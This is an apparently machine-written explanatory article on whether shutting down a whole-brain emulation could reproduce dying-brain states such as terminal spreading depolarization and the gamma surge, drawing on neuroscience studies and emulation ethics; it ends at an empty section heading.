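# Crashes, abrupt halts and dying-brain states in the shutdown of brain emulations

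## What a brain emulation is and the ways it can stop

A brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a computer simulation that copies the structure and cell behaviour of one brain closely enough to reproduce how that brain works. Nobody has made one of a mouse or a human, and nobody knows for sure whether it is possible. If somebody succeeds, the emulation might have the experiences that the original brain would have had, and the people running it would have to think about what happens when it stops.

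A biological brain passes through a sequence of states when its blood supply stops. Soon afterward, activity stops across the whole cortex (the brain's outer layer) at about the same time. In some dying patients the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, shows a brief rise in fast rhythms called the gamma surge. Later, a slow wave called terminal spreading depolarization crosses the tissue. Cells lose their electrical charge as it passes, and they die if the blood doesn't return. These states raise the question, still open, of whether an emulation that crashes, degrades or halts could go through anything similar, and whether that would be distressing.

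### States, steps and levels of detail

The usual account of how an emulation would work comes out of a workshop held in Oxford in 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, start from a scan: take a brain, image its structure in fine detail, turn the images into a software model, run the model. They express the running part in two short equations:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

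The state, x(t), is the full set of numbers that describes the emulation at one instant, such as voltages, synapse strengths and chemical concentrations. I is the input from the senses. The update rule f computes the state one time step later from the current state and the input, and g converts the state into output, such as commands to muscles. Running an emulation means applying f again and again.

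The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest kind of spiking cell, illustrates one application of the update rule. Its state at any instant is little more than one voltage. If it rests at −70 millivolts and drifts back towards rest with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and the computer advances in steps of 1 millisecond, the new voltage after each step is V + (1/20) × (−70 − V + input). A cell at −60 with no input goes to −60.5. With an input worth 25 millivolts, it goes to −59.25. When the voltage passes a threshold (−50, perhaps), the program records a spike, passes it on to the connected cells and resets the voltage. A thousand steps make one second of simulated time. The results are the same whether the computer takes a second or a week to calculate them, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow for an emulation that runs at a different speed from the original.

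Two systems can produce the same outputs through different internal processes, and Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the word "emulation" for a model whose internal dynamics match the original's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write like the diarist, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there isn't one. A program that imitates a person's writing could likewise print a moving account of its last moments without any internal state resembling a dying brain's.

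An emulation can't match the original brain perfectly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in the state will grow until the two drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a looser standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would behave in a way the original could have, and if it had a way of dying, the original could have died that way too.

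Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that the builders need rather little understanding of the brain as a whole. They need a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change. They give the example of coherent oscillation. If it emerges from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will produce it, whether or not anyone understands why. By the same reasoning, nobody would have to program a dying process into an emulation. If the process comes from what cells do when their energy runs out, a good enough simulation of the cells will reproduce it.

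The field's main unsettled question is how detailed an emulation must be. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala presented at the workshop. At level 4, the state includes each neuron's firing and the changing condition of its synapses. The voltage cell above belongs at this level. Level 5 adds the electrical detail of the cell membrane, which consists of ion channels, currents and ion concentrations. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the substances that cells use and produce as they burn fuel. Level 7 adds proteins and gene expression, level 10 single molecules and level 11 quantum interactions. Finer levels need far more computing power, and each level has a characteristic time scale that limits how long a step can be. Zanichelli and colleagues put a resolution of microseconds or better at the emulation end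 of their own scale, which means at least a million updates per simulated second.

In an informal poll at the workshop, which I wouldn't rely on heavily, participants generally chose levels 4 to 6 as the detail an emulation would need. Two thought something coarser might do, and two thought that parts of levels 8 or 9, the states and positions of protein complexes, might be necessary at least to begin with. All of these answers depend on an assumption called scale separation, which is that at some level the finer details stop making a difference, as the exact currents in a chip make no difference to the sum it computes. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. They also mention an experiment that gives some reason for caution, in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances do sometimes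 grow into changes of behaviour.

Its participants were estimating what a working brain needs, and a brain without oxygen may depend on chemistry that modellers can leave out when the brain is healthy.

### Where the research stands

Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. When they published, in the autumn of 2025, the most advanced models were of very small animals. Simulations of the worm *C. elegans* with a simulated body reproduced basic behaviours. Whole-brain models of the adult fruit fly, built on its wiring diagram, predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. Models of the larval zebrafish reproduced its habit of swimming along with a moving scene. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone had densely reconstructed was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest piece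 of human brain was about the same size, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its neurons. Some groups had run simulations approaching the human brain in size, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons, so their size is little evidence of how closely they resemble any actual brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues rated models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. Most leave out neuromodulation, the slow chemical signalling that shifts whole circuits from one mode to another. Nobody has shown that any of these models has experiences, and the review does not cover consciousness.

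### The principle of analogy

Sandberg, who began as a computational neuroscientist, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he switched off his office computer one evening and realised he was also deleting a neural network. He wondered whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

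For complex emulations, Sandberg (2014) proposed the principle of analogy in *Ethics of brain emulations* as a way to judge how to treat virtual animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as saying that people should suppose an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system", and should treat it as they would the original. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. An experimenter who would give the living animal a painkiller should give the emulated one a virtual painkiller, or leave the pain signals out of the simulation.

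Sandberg doesn't claim to know that emulated mice feel anything. He thinks people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it, so he prefers to be "better safe than sorry". The principle is a rule for acting without that knowledge. In an argument about shutdown, it lets us apply what we know about the animal to its emulation, but we still need other evidence of what a dying animal feels.

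Under the principle, an emulation deserves the same treatment as the animal only "absent countervailing evidence". Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* asked Sandberg what would count as such evidence. He replied that a simple case would be internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's. The counterpart of an epileptic seizure might also suggest that there is likely no consciousness, he said, but this was getting closer to something worrisome. A terminal state, meaning any state between the start of a failure and the last activity, is similarly hard to judge, because it looks nothing like a healthy waking brain but a real animal may go through the same thing. It is therefore best compared with the state of a dying animal, so the principle is only as informative as our knowledge of dying animals.

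In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) reports Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness might depend on the particular hardware of neurons, for instance on the way they pass information back and forth between electrical and chemical form. If so, copying the pattern of activity wouldn't copy the experience, and an emulation would need much finer detail, perhaps below the level of the neuron, to have a chance of being conscious. Chomanski doesn't settle the dispute, but he thinks the chances of success are high enough to deserve serious ethical thought. That seems the right attitude to shutdown too. Mandelbaum's objection would defeat a claim that emulations do suffer, but it is a weaker objection to a rule for treating them while nobody knows whether they can, unless one is close to certain that he is right.

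### Freeze, computing fault and simulated energy failure

Stopping an emulation could mean at least three different things, and they do very different things to the state.

In a freeze, all computation stops at once, between two time steps. The computer finishes the step that took the cell to −60.5 millivolts and doesn't begin the next one. The number stays in memory unless someone wipes it, and either way the update rule no longer acts on it. No simulated cell runs short of anything. If the operators have a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state, they can restart from it later, and the saved numbers contain no record of the gap. Running the emulation very slowly isn't a partial freeze, since the same states still follow each other in the same order.

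A computing fault is a failure of the hardware or software that runs the emulation. A bit might flip in a stored synapse strength, or one processor might fail while the others keep running. Partial failure is quite likely to be possible in practice, because a large emulation won't fit on one chip. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest single chips they mention hold 288 gigabytes, so the state would have to be spread over at least four to seven chips. If one chip fails and the program keeps going, the remaining cells receive no signals from the lost part of the brain, and the update rule continues from a damaged state. If the program halts as soon as it detects the error, the result is close to a freeze.

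In a simulated energy failure, the computer works correctly but the simulated tissue runs short of energy. A researcher studying stroke might set the model's oxygen supply to zero, or a simulated heart might stop. The computer then calculates the consequences: the pumps that keep ions in place slow down, ions leak and voltages drift. This is the event that resembles a biological death. It can happen only in a model that tracks energy supply, so it can't happen in a cell modeled as a single voltage.

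People say "pulling the plug" both for turning off a patient's ventilator and for cutting power to a computer. Turning off the ventilator deprives the patient's brain of oxygen, which sets off the dying sequence. In a brain emulation, the blood supply is a set of numbers that stops changing when the computer loses power. If the rest of the simulation really does stop at the same moment, the simulated brain never enters the oxygen-deprived state that sets off that sequence.

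Such events can be accidental, and they can be common. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg writes that anybody with access to the system can erase or change an emulation's mental states, and that its survival depends on hardware it may not control.

### The argument about shutdown

The worry that stopping an emulation might put it through something like a bad death rests on four premises:

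1. Dying brains pass through organised or intense activity.
2. The dying person or animal experiences that activity.
3. The experience is distressing.
4. An emulation that fails or halts would reproduce it.

If all four are true, then how someone stops an emulation matters morally.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Perhaps only a few brains show organised activity near death, and most just fade. The activity could be common but not experienced, just as people in a generalised epileptic seizure have very intense brain activity and usually no awareness. The experience could be neutral or even pleasant. And even if dying is dreadful for animals, software might stop in a way that never produces the dying sequence. Evidence about one premise is therefore mostly not evidence about the others, so a recording from a dying rat can't show what a power cut does to a simulation.

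The fourth premise is ambiguous because "it" could mean the activity or the experience. An emulation might reproduce the activity, with every simulated voltage following the course it would take in dying tissue, and still have no experience, as Mandelbaum objects. We can use neuron models and facts about computers to determine whether the activity would recur, but whether the experience would come with it depends on the philosophy of mind. The principle of analogy is a precaution for that second question and doesn't answer it.

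The conclusion also requires the fourth premise to be true of some ways of stopping and false of others. For example, a simulated energy failure might reproduce the dying sequence while a freeze doesn't. If every method led to the same distress, stopping an emulation would be bad, but the choice of method wouldn't matter.

People can easily overrate the odds that every premise in a chain like this is true. For illustration, someone who gives the first premise an even chance, and each later one an even chance given those before it, should give all four together a chance of one in sixteen, about 6 percent. Even that would be enough to choose a freeze over a simulated energy failure if the freeze required nothing extra. If a premise is false, stopping an emulation may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to its last moments, such as the loss of the life it would have gone on to have.

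## Terminal spreading depolarization and whether it could be felt

Terminal spreading depolarization is the most extreme disturbance measured in living brain tissue. Pensato, Ospel and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading depolarization*, rank an epileptic seizure second, with chemical changes several orders of magnitude smaller. By size alone, the wave is the obvious candidate for the intense activity in the first premise. But whether a dying person could feel it depends less on its size than on what the cortex is still doing when it arrives.

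### From fast activity to silence

In 1961 three researchers described the sequence of EEG changes in cats breathing pure nitrogen. Nothing changed at first, but within 10 to 20 seconds the EEG showed the fast rhythms of an aroused animal, then slow waves of 1 to 5 cycles a second, and finally a flat line. Charpier (2023), in *Between life and death*, extends the sequence to the depolarization that follows if oxygen doesn't return, drawing mainly on experiments in rats and recordings from patients.

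| Stage | Rats, time since oxygen or blood flow stopped | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fast activity (the gamma surge) | 10–35 seconds | In some dying patients, at varying times |
| Slow waves | After or overlapping the fast activity, for about 10 seconds | Within seconds in people who faint |
| Flat EEG | 30–60 seconds | About 10 seconds after the last heartbeat in one fainting patient; usually by the last heartbeat in dying patients |
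| Depolarization wave | 50–120 seconds | Median 3.9 minutes after the final drop in blood flow begins |
| Final silence | After the wave, unless oxygen returns | After the wave, unless oxygen returns |

Times in one column can't be converted to times in the other by a fixed factor. Experimenters cut off a rat's supply abruptly, while a dying patient's circulation usually fails over several minutes, so the times are measured from different events. Rodents also have a faster metabolism.

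Charpier thinks consciousness probably disappears before the EEG goes flat. The most direct human evidence is a 1943 experiment, which Charpier calls unethical, in which researchers compressed the neck arteries of prisoners and schizophrenic patients. The subjects' eyes fixed within 5 to 7 seconds and they slumped about a second later, while the EEG showed slow waves. Slow waves don't prove unconsciousness, since people with one disorder of breathing rhythm can stay conscious during them. Still, the subjects collapsed within seconds of losing blood flow, long before the depolarization would begin.

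### How the cells lose their charge

A resting neuron is a bit like a charged battery. For each molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, its sodium-potassium pumps push three sodium ions out and pull two potassium ions in. These pumps use roughly half of the ATP consumed in mammalian gray matter, according to *The Critical Role of Spreading Depolarizations in Early Brain Injury* (Andrew, Hartings and colleagues, 2022).

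When oxygen runs out, neurons first stop firing. Falling ATP opens certain potassium channels, potassium leaves, and the inside of the cell becomes more negative, which makes it harder for the cell to fire. Synapses also release less transmitter. Oxygen drops across the whole cortex at about the same time, so firing stops everywhere nearly at once, which is called nonspreading depression. The cells are still alive and still hold most of their charge, and they save energy by not firing.

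Ions keep leaking across neurons' membranes, and the failing pumps can't put them back. Potassium builds up outside the cells and raises their voltage. Past a threshold, channels open and let sodium and calcium rush in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Most of the depolarization takes only seconds at any one spot. It begins at one or more points and spreads through the gray matter at 2 to 9 millimetres a minute.

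Andrew and colleagues give concentrations that show how little is left. Potassium falls from 135 to about 105 millimolar inside the cell and rises from 3 to about 60 outside. Sodium rises from 10 to about 40 inside and falls from 145 to 60 outside. The Nernst equation converts each pair into the voltage at which that ion would stop flowing, which at body temperature is roughly 61.5 × log₁₀(outside/inside) millivolts:

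- potassium: from −102 to −15 millivolts
- sodium: from +71 to +11 millivolts

A neuron signals by opening channels that pull its voltage toward the equilibrium voltage of either sodium or potassium. These two voltages are normally 173 millivolts apart, but during spreading depolarization the gap shrinks to about 26. In rats, the cell's voltage settles at around −20 millivolts because negatively charged proteins can't leave the cell. Water follows the ions in, and the cells swell.

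Parts of the mechanism are still disputed. Andrew and colleagues don't know which channel carries the main current, and they doubt that potassium or the transmitter glutamate sets off the wave naturally, while Charpier thinks glutamate receptors contribute to its development. Charpier puts ATP at 13 to 18 percent of normal when the wave begins, whereas Pensato and colleagues argue that most of the fall in ATP comes after it. These disagreements matter little for what a patient might feel, but they would matter to someone building a simulation. Even so, a standard model of nerve-cell currents does produce a similar wave when the modeller switches the pumps off.

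### Nine dying patients

Standard EEG filters distort or remove very slow voltage changes, and until recently nobody had documented the whole sequence in dying people. Dreier, Major and colleagues (2018), in *Terminal Spreading Depolarization and Electrical Silence in Death of Human Cerebral Cortex*, recorded it in nine patients in Berlin and Cincinnati. The patients, aged 29 to 78, already had electrodes in place because of devastating brain injuries. Three had bleeding from an aneurysm, one had a massive stroke and five had head injuries. After discussions with the families, doctors withdrew life support and removed the breathing tubes while the recordings continued.

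Four patients had a strip of six electrodes, spaced 1 centimetre apart, on the surface of the cortex. The other five had a probe in the frontal lobe that ran through the cortex into the white matter, with eight contacts spaced 2.2 millimetres apart. The amplifiers could pick up the slow voltage shift that marks a depolarization.

Circulation stopped completely a median of 23 minutes after withdrawal of treatment. In eight of the nine patients, nonspreading depression silenced the whole electrode array at once while brain oxygen was falling steeply. In the three whose breathing the team could track, breathing stopped at the same time. Dreier and colleagues found that the spreading depolarization started a median of 3.9 minutes after the final drop in perfusion began (interquartile range 2.6 to 6.3 minutes). It followed nonspreading depression by 13 to 266 seconds.

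That last range comes from six patients, with gaps of 13, 53, 73, 78, 106 and 266 seconds. The longest gap is the least certain, because the wave in that patient was small and its spread from one electrode contact to the next was unclear. In the man with the 78-second gap, the wave came when pressure inside his skull rose high enough to cut off the brain's blood supply, more than three hours before doctors removed his breathing tube.

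Three patients had no usable gap between cortical silence and the wave. Thiopental, a barbiturate, had silenced one woman's cortex hours before her circulation stopped, and the wave still occurred. One man's recording ended too early to show a wave. In the third patient, a 78-year-old woman, the wave came first. It began 7 minutes before her circulation stopped, while her cortex was still active, and silenced the tissue at the electrode where it started. Nonspreading depression then silenced the rest while the wave was still travelling.

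The study covered only nine patients, all with badly damaged brains, and the researchers analysed the recordings unblinded. Five of the nine had already had depolarization waves in the preceding days. But the same team saw the usual order in five rats with healthy brains, and animal experiments have shown it since 1947, so the patients' injuries are unlikely to have caused it.

### Migraine aura

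People perceive depolarization waves in a working cortex as migraine aura, the flickering light, blind spot or tingling that some people get around the time of a migraine. Aristides Leão, who discovered these waves in rabbits, proposed in the 1940s that aura and loss of circulation involve the same change in the cortex. Lemale, Lückl and colleagues (2022), in *Migraine Aura, Transient Ischemic Attacks, Stroke, and Dying of the Brain*, place the two on one continuum. The pumps recharge the cells in a minute or two if the tissue has a good blood supply, but the cells stay depolarized until they die if it has none.

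Pensato and colleagues match the symptoms of an aura to the activity of neurons as a wave of depolarization passes. Neurons at the front of the wave fire together in a burst that lasts 1 to 5 seconds at any one spot, and the person sees flickering or feels tingling. The depolarized cells then can't fire, and a blind spot or numb patch follows. The symptoms spread gradually because the wave moves slowly.

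What a person feels during an aura therefore seems to depend on the burst and the loss of activity after it. A cortex that has been silent for a minute has no activity to lose. Pensato and colleagues conclude that a wave in such tissue won't produce a percept, and this is the main reason to think that the terminal wave usually goes unfelt.

Strokes offer a partial test, in people who are awake, of whether depolarization waves can be felt. Stroke patients usually have more and longer waves than people with migraine aura, yet their symptoms typically arrive suddenly and over a large area instead of spreading slowly. Pensato and colleagues attribute the sudden deficit to nonspreading depression, which silences the blood-starved region before the first wave arrives. Occasionally a wave spreads into cortex that is still working, and the patient may then have an aura. This is roughly what we would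 expect if people can feel the wave only where there is activity for it to change.

Auras are also evidence about the third premise, that the experience is distressing. They are usually mild and leave no lasting damage. The headache can be awful, but the same type of headache occurs in migraine without aura, which Lemale and colleagues think generally involves no depolarization wave. The pain is therefore weak evidence of what depolarization itself feels like.

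### The case for a felt wave

Kondziella, Olsen and colleagues (2019), in *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study*, were less willing to rule out experience. They pointed out that neurons are still charged during the silent phase and their synaptic terminals remain highly active, so a flat recording from the cortex might miss something. They also thought the terminal wave might cause bright lights or tunnel vision, as a migraine aura can. Dreier and Lemale co-wrote both this paper and the 2026 review, so people who know the recordings well have answered the question differently. Neither answer is based on testimony from anyone whose terminal wave was recorded.

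The survey is weak evidence that terminal depolarization causes near-death experiences. Of 1,037 people recruited online, 13.0 percent of those with migraine aura had had a near-death experience by a standard questionnaire, against 6.1 percent of those without aura. The recruitment notice mentioned both near-death experiences and headache, which could have attracted people interested in either. More importantly, 121 of the 286 people who claimed such an experience said their lives hadn't really been in danger, so a terminal depolarization can't explain what they went through. A shared trait, such as a tendency for features of dreaming sleep to intrude into waking life, could explain the association equally well. That tendency was the hypothesis that led to the survey.

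A better objection is that the wave might create activity where there was none. Charpier describes a rat brain slice in which an oxygen-starved neuron fired a burst as it depolarized, and another slice in which a brief fast rhythm accompanied the start of the depolarization. If those bursts last as long as they do in healthy tissue, a wave moving at 2 to 9 millimetres a minute would have an active strip less than a millimetre wide.

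A strip that thin can evidently produce flickering in a migraine, but the rest of the migraine patient's cortex is awake, while the dying patient's is flat and its synapses are mostly not working. Anyone who thinks experience requires distant regions to work together can dismiss the burst. If local activity in the visual cortex is enough, there is slightly more reason to take the burst seriously, though it's hard to see how such a strip could produce fear or air hunger.

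### Waves in cortex that is still active

The argument from order doesn't cover the 78-year-old woman, whose cortex was still active when the wave began, but there are other reasons to doubt that she felt much. A wave causes a noticeable aura only if it crosses a region whose activity reaches awareness, such as the visual cortex, and her electrodes were over the right frontal lobe. She was dying of liver and kidney failure, and her lungs and circulation were failing too, so she may well have been unconscious. She had also had 13 waves in the preceding days, so this one wasn't a new kind of event for her brain until the loss of circulation made it permanent.

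Her case may be unusual among people whose hearts stop, but a wave often comes early when the brain dies while the heart keeps beating, for instance after a severe haemorrhage. Kondziella and colleagues show a recording from one such patient, in which the first wave of the final cluster crossed active cortex and silenced it. This patient's circulation continued for most of a day. The usual order therefore applies to circulatory arrest and shouldn't be assumed for every death.

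Spreading depolarizations vary more in their effect on active cortex than their older name, "spreading depression", implies. Nasretdinov, Vinokurova and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity of cortical activity changes beyond depression during Spreading Depolarizations*, examined 1,351 waves in 26 sedated patients with bleeding around the brain. Activity fell during 64 percent of the waves, didn't change significantly during 26 percent and rose during 10 percent.

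To find out why, they triggered 211 waves in 13 anaesthetised rats and recorded at different depths. A wave that went through the full depth of the cortex silenced all of it. When a wave stopped partway, the deep layers kept working, and their slow rhythms carried up to the surface electrodes, making the depolarized tissue look active. Neurons in a zone about 0.3 millimetres thick, just below where the wave stopped, kept firing in fast rhythms throughout.

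This finding weakens any claim that a depolarization wave always causes electrical silence, and it makes the woman's case harder to interpret. It weakens the argument about the usual sequence less, because after circulation stops the deep layers are silent too, so there are no slow rhythms to carry to the surface. The patients in the 2023 study still had blood flowing to the brain, and their most variable signal was slow activity, which is weak evidence of vivid experience. Fast activity, which people more often associate with being awake, fell more consistently.

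### Recovery after the wave

Cells can recover from terminal depolarization, which researchers who work with rodents call the "wave of death". In rats with a blocked brain artery, Lemale and colleagues report, no neurons in the worst-affected area die if blood flow returns within about 15 minutes, even though the cells have stayed depolarized for most of that time. A little blood still reaches that tissue. After cardiac arrest none does, and Andrew and colleagues estimate that neurons start to die at about 5 minutes. The point beyond which a cell can't recover varies with cell type and conditions, and no recording can currently pinpoint it.

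Charpier describes experiments that restored oxygen to suffocated rats 2 to 4 minutes after cutting it off, when their neurons had already depolarized. In about 60 percent of cases, the neurons slowly regained their charge. The currents involved produced a small, slow wave at the surface of the brain, called the "wave of resuscitation". Firing, cortical rhythms and pupil reflexes then returned. The wave didn't appear when resuscitation failed, and nothing in the earlier recordings distinguished the rats that would recover from those that wouldn't. Charpier expects the same wave to be detectable in people, but the evidence so far comes from rodents.

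The depolarization therefore can't serve as the moment of death. Doctors declare donors dead between 2 and 10 minutes after circulation stops when organs are donated after circulatory death, so the wave may come before or after the declaration. It also can't mark the end of all possible experience. If blood flow returns in time, the cortex goes through a second period of partial, disordered activity as it recovers, and a survivor's near-death memory could have formed then or in the seconds before the EEG went flat.

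## The surge of fast brain activity near cardiac arrest

The gamma surge comes before the cortex falls silent, while its cells still hold their charge and its synapses still work. That makes it a likelier source of experience than the depolarization wave, which usually arrives after the cortex has gone silent. Much of the research comes from Jimo Borjigin's laboratory at the University of Michigan. Few people now doubt that a surge happens in some dying brains. The dispute is mostly about where it comes from and whether fast activity is good evidence of experience.

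### The rat experiments

In 2013 Borjigin's group fixed electrodes to the skulls of rats and recorded their brain activity while they were awake, under ketamine and xylazine anaesthesia, and after an injection of potassium chloride had stopped their hearts. According to Shaw's critical review, *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* (2024), a fairly strong rhythm of around 40 cycles a second (Hz) appeared across the cortex about 10 seconds after the heart stopped. It lasted up to 20 seconds before the EEG went flat, and was stronger and better synchronised than the same rats' gamma activity when awake. Borjigin Lab's *Human brains show larger than life activity at moment of death* quotes the team's conclusion that a mammal's brain can generate "neural correlates of heightened conscious processing at near-death".

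Suffocation has a similar effect. In *Asphyxia-activated corticocardiac signaling accelerates onset of cardiac arrest*, Li, Mabrouk and colleagues (2015) deprived rats of oxygen while monitoring the brain, the heart and the release of transmitters in the cortex. They found a strong, sustained increase in the connections between cortical regions, as measured from the EEG, and an immediate release of many transmitters (more than a dozen, according to *Near death brain signalling speeds cardiac demise*, a news summary of the study). After the heart rate had fallen steeply, the brain's signals synchronized with the heartbeat.

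The team then blocked the nerve signals the brain sends to control the organs. The heart took longer to reach its fatal rhythm, and cortical activity lasted longer, even though the rats still had no oxygen. Li and colleagues concluded that the suffocating brain sets off a "brainstorm" that speeds up its own death and the heart's. At least some of the activity may therefore be part of an emergency response that regulates the body, and people are usually unaware of how their brains regulate their hearts.

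### Coherence and phase-amplitude coupling

The claim that these brains might be conscious depends more on how organised the gamma activity is than on how much of it there is. Researchers measure this organisation in two main ways.

Coherence measures how steadily two electrodes keep time with each other at a given frequency f. If x and y are the two signals, then

C(f) = |Sxy(f)|² / (Sxx(f) × Syy(f))

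Sxx and Syy are the power of x and y at that frequency. Sxy, the cross-spectrum, is averaged over many short stretches of the recording, typically 2 seconds each, and takes account of which signal leads and by how much. If x leads y by the same few milliseconds in every stretch, the contributions add up and C is close to 1. If the lead keeps changing, they cancel and C is close to 0. A high value can mean that two regions are communicating or that both electrodes are picking up the same distant source.

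Phase-amplitude coupling measures whether a fast rhythm gets stronger and weaker in step with a slow one. At each moment the analyst takes the amplitude A of the fast rhythm and the phase φ of the slow one (its position in the cycle, as an angle), and computes

M = |average of A × e^(iφ)|

Suppose we sample only the peaks of the slow wave, where e^(iφ) is 1, and the troughs, where it is −1. If the fast rhythm has amplitude 3 at the peaks and 1 at the troughs, M is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If its amplitude is 2 at both, M is 0. To test the result, the analyst shuffles the data to destroy any real relationship between the two rhythms, recomputes M many times, and reports how many standard deviations the original value lies above the mean of the shuffled values.

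In healthy people, both measures rise during some kinds of conscious processing. Shlobin, Aru and colleagues (2023), in *What happens in the brain when we die*, cite an experiment in which gamma rhythms in distant parts of the brain synchronised when people consciously perceived a face. One explanation is that synchrony combines features processed by separate groups of neurons, such as colour and shape, into a single perceived object. Coupling between slow and fast rhythms occurs when people recall memories, and may let distant regions coordinate. On this reasoning, a dying brain that shows both may be perceiving or remembering something.

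### Recordings from dying patients

Doctors had seen hints of a surge in people before the rat experiments. Shaw recounts a 2009 report on seven terminally ill patients wearing monitors that reduce the EEG to a single score for depth of anaesthesia. All seven patients' scores spiked just after their blood pressure disappeared, typically for 30 to 80 seconds. Raw data survived for only one patient, and they showed gamma activity. In a later series of 35 patients by the same team, almost half of those who weren't already brain-dead had a spike, and none of the brain-dead patients did. This suggests the brain produces the spike, but muscle activity could account for some of the difference, because brain-dead patients also don't try to breathe or move their faces.

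*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (Vicente, Rizzuto and colleagues, 2022) reports brain activity recorded by electrodes over the whole scalp of a patient who died during a test for something else. The patient, an 87-year-old man, had fallen and bled over both sides of his brain. Surgeons removed the blood on the left. Two days later he got worse, and an EEG showed at least 12 seizures in the left hemisphere. Activity then faded on the left, and later on both sides. His heart stopped 26 seconds after that, and doctors did not try to restart it because he had a do-not-resuscitate order.

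The researchers analysed 900 seconds of the recording and compared four 30-second windows:

| Window | Power, 30–60 Hz (µV²) | Share of total | Power, 80–150 Hz (µV²) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the seizures | 0.058 | 1.4% | 0.038 | 0.9% |
| Left side suppressed | 0.051 | 2.6% | 0.040 | 2.0% |
| Both sides suppressed, just before the heart stopped | 0.140 | 5.6% | 0.204 | 8.4% |
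| 90–120 seconds after the heart stopped | 0.019 | 2.3% | 0.020 | 2.3% |

Gamma power rose in the half-minute before his heart stopped. Afterwards it was lower than in any earlier window, but its share of total power was about double what it had been at the start, because slow waves had shrunk even more. Since total power was much lower, this larger share is weak evidence of a burst of activity after the heart has stopped. Coherence in the gamma range hardly changed. Coupling between gamma and the slower alpha rhythm was strongest about three minutes before his heart stopped, at 6.9 standard deviations above chance in the higher gamma band.

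Since alpha-gamma coupling also occurs when healthy people remember things, Vicente and colleagues speculated that it might support a last "recall of life". They also cautioned that the man's brain was injured and swollen, that he'd had seizures, and that he was on large doses of anticonvulsants. A build-up of carbon dioxide could have caused the gamma surge, and they had no normal recording to compare it with.

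Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues in Borjigin's group reviewed deaths since 2014 in Michigan's neurological intensive care unit for *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (2023). They found four patients whose EEG was being recorded when doctors, with the families' approval, withdrew the ventilator. Three had brain damage from an earlier cardiac arrest and one had a large haemorrhage. All were in a deep coma, scoring 3 or 4 on a scale whose minimum is 3.

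In two of the four patients, gamma power rose within seconds of the ventilator's removal, by a factor of 2 to 391 depending on the patient and the site. Coupling also rose. Coherence increased first in what some researchers call the posterior hot zone, where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and then, as the heart slowed, between that zone and the prefrontal cortex on the opposite side of the head. Some theorists think conscious perception arises in the hot zone, and activity there has predicted what sleepers report dreaming about.

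The surge in these patients began while the heart was still beating, apparently triggered by the loss of oxygen. *Do not go gently into that good night* (Koch, 2023), a commentary on the study, gives the time from ventilator removal to the last heartbeat as 10 to 25 minutes. In one of the two patients, a 24-year-old woman, high-frequency activity also returned when an external pacemaker steadied her failing heartbeat, and waned in between. The paced beats may simply have sent a little more blood to her brain.

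The two patients with a surge were also the only two with a history of seizures. The younger woman had had them only during her pregnancies, and the other patient had gone into prolonged seizure a day before her terminal cardiac arrest. A specialist found no seizures on either patient's EEG in the last 24 hours. If seizure history had nothing to do with the surge, the two pairs would still match one time in six, so the match is only a reason for suspicion. The same two patients were also the only ones whose heart rate rose after the ventilator came off. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the surge needs a working autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and other organs. Four patients are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

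An earlier Canadian series, *Electroencephalographic Recordings During Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Norton, Gibson and colleagues, 2016), seems to contradict these findings. It also followed four patients. In three of them, the EEG went flat before blood pressure and heart rhythm ceased, by 1.5 minutes, 4 minutes and just over 10 minutes. The fourth had isolated slow bursts for more than ten minutes after the heart's electrical activity ended, though the researchers thought these might be an artefact. After cardiac arrest, none of the four showed a well-defined EEG state like the one in the rats.

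Norton and colleagues recorded only from the forehead and only up to 30 Hz, so they would have missed most gamma activity. They did see bursts of faster activity in two patients several minutes before blood pressure was lost, but an experienced EEG reader thought these could be muscle activity. Their recordings are good evidence that the cortex often goes quiet before the heart stops, but they provide very little evidence about whether a gamma surge comes first.

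How often the surge occurs is very uncertain. It appeared in two of four patients, which gives a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 93 percent. In PsyPost's *Scientists observe a surge of activity correlated with consciousness in the dying brain* (2023), Borjigin says that researchers need data from more patients to learn how common it is. There doesn't seem to be a larger full-scalp series from 2025 or 2026. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis*, a theoretical paper proposing that dying people may have a final dream, still relies on the Michigan patients for its human evidence.

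### How cells could produce the surge

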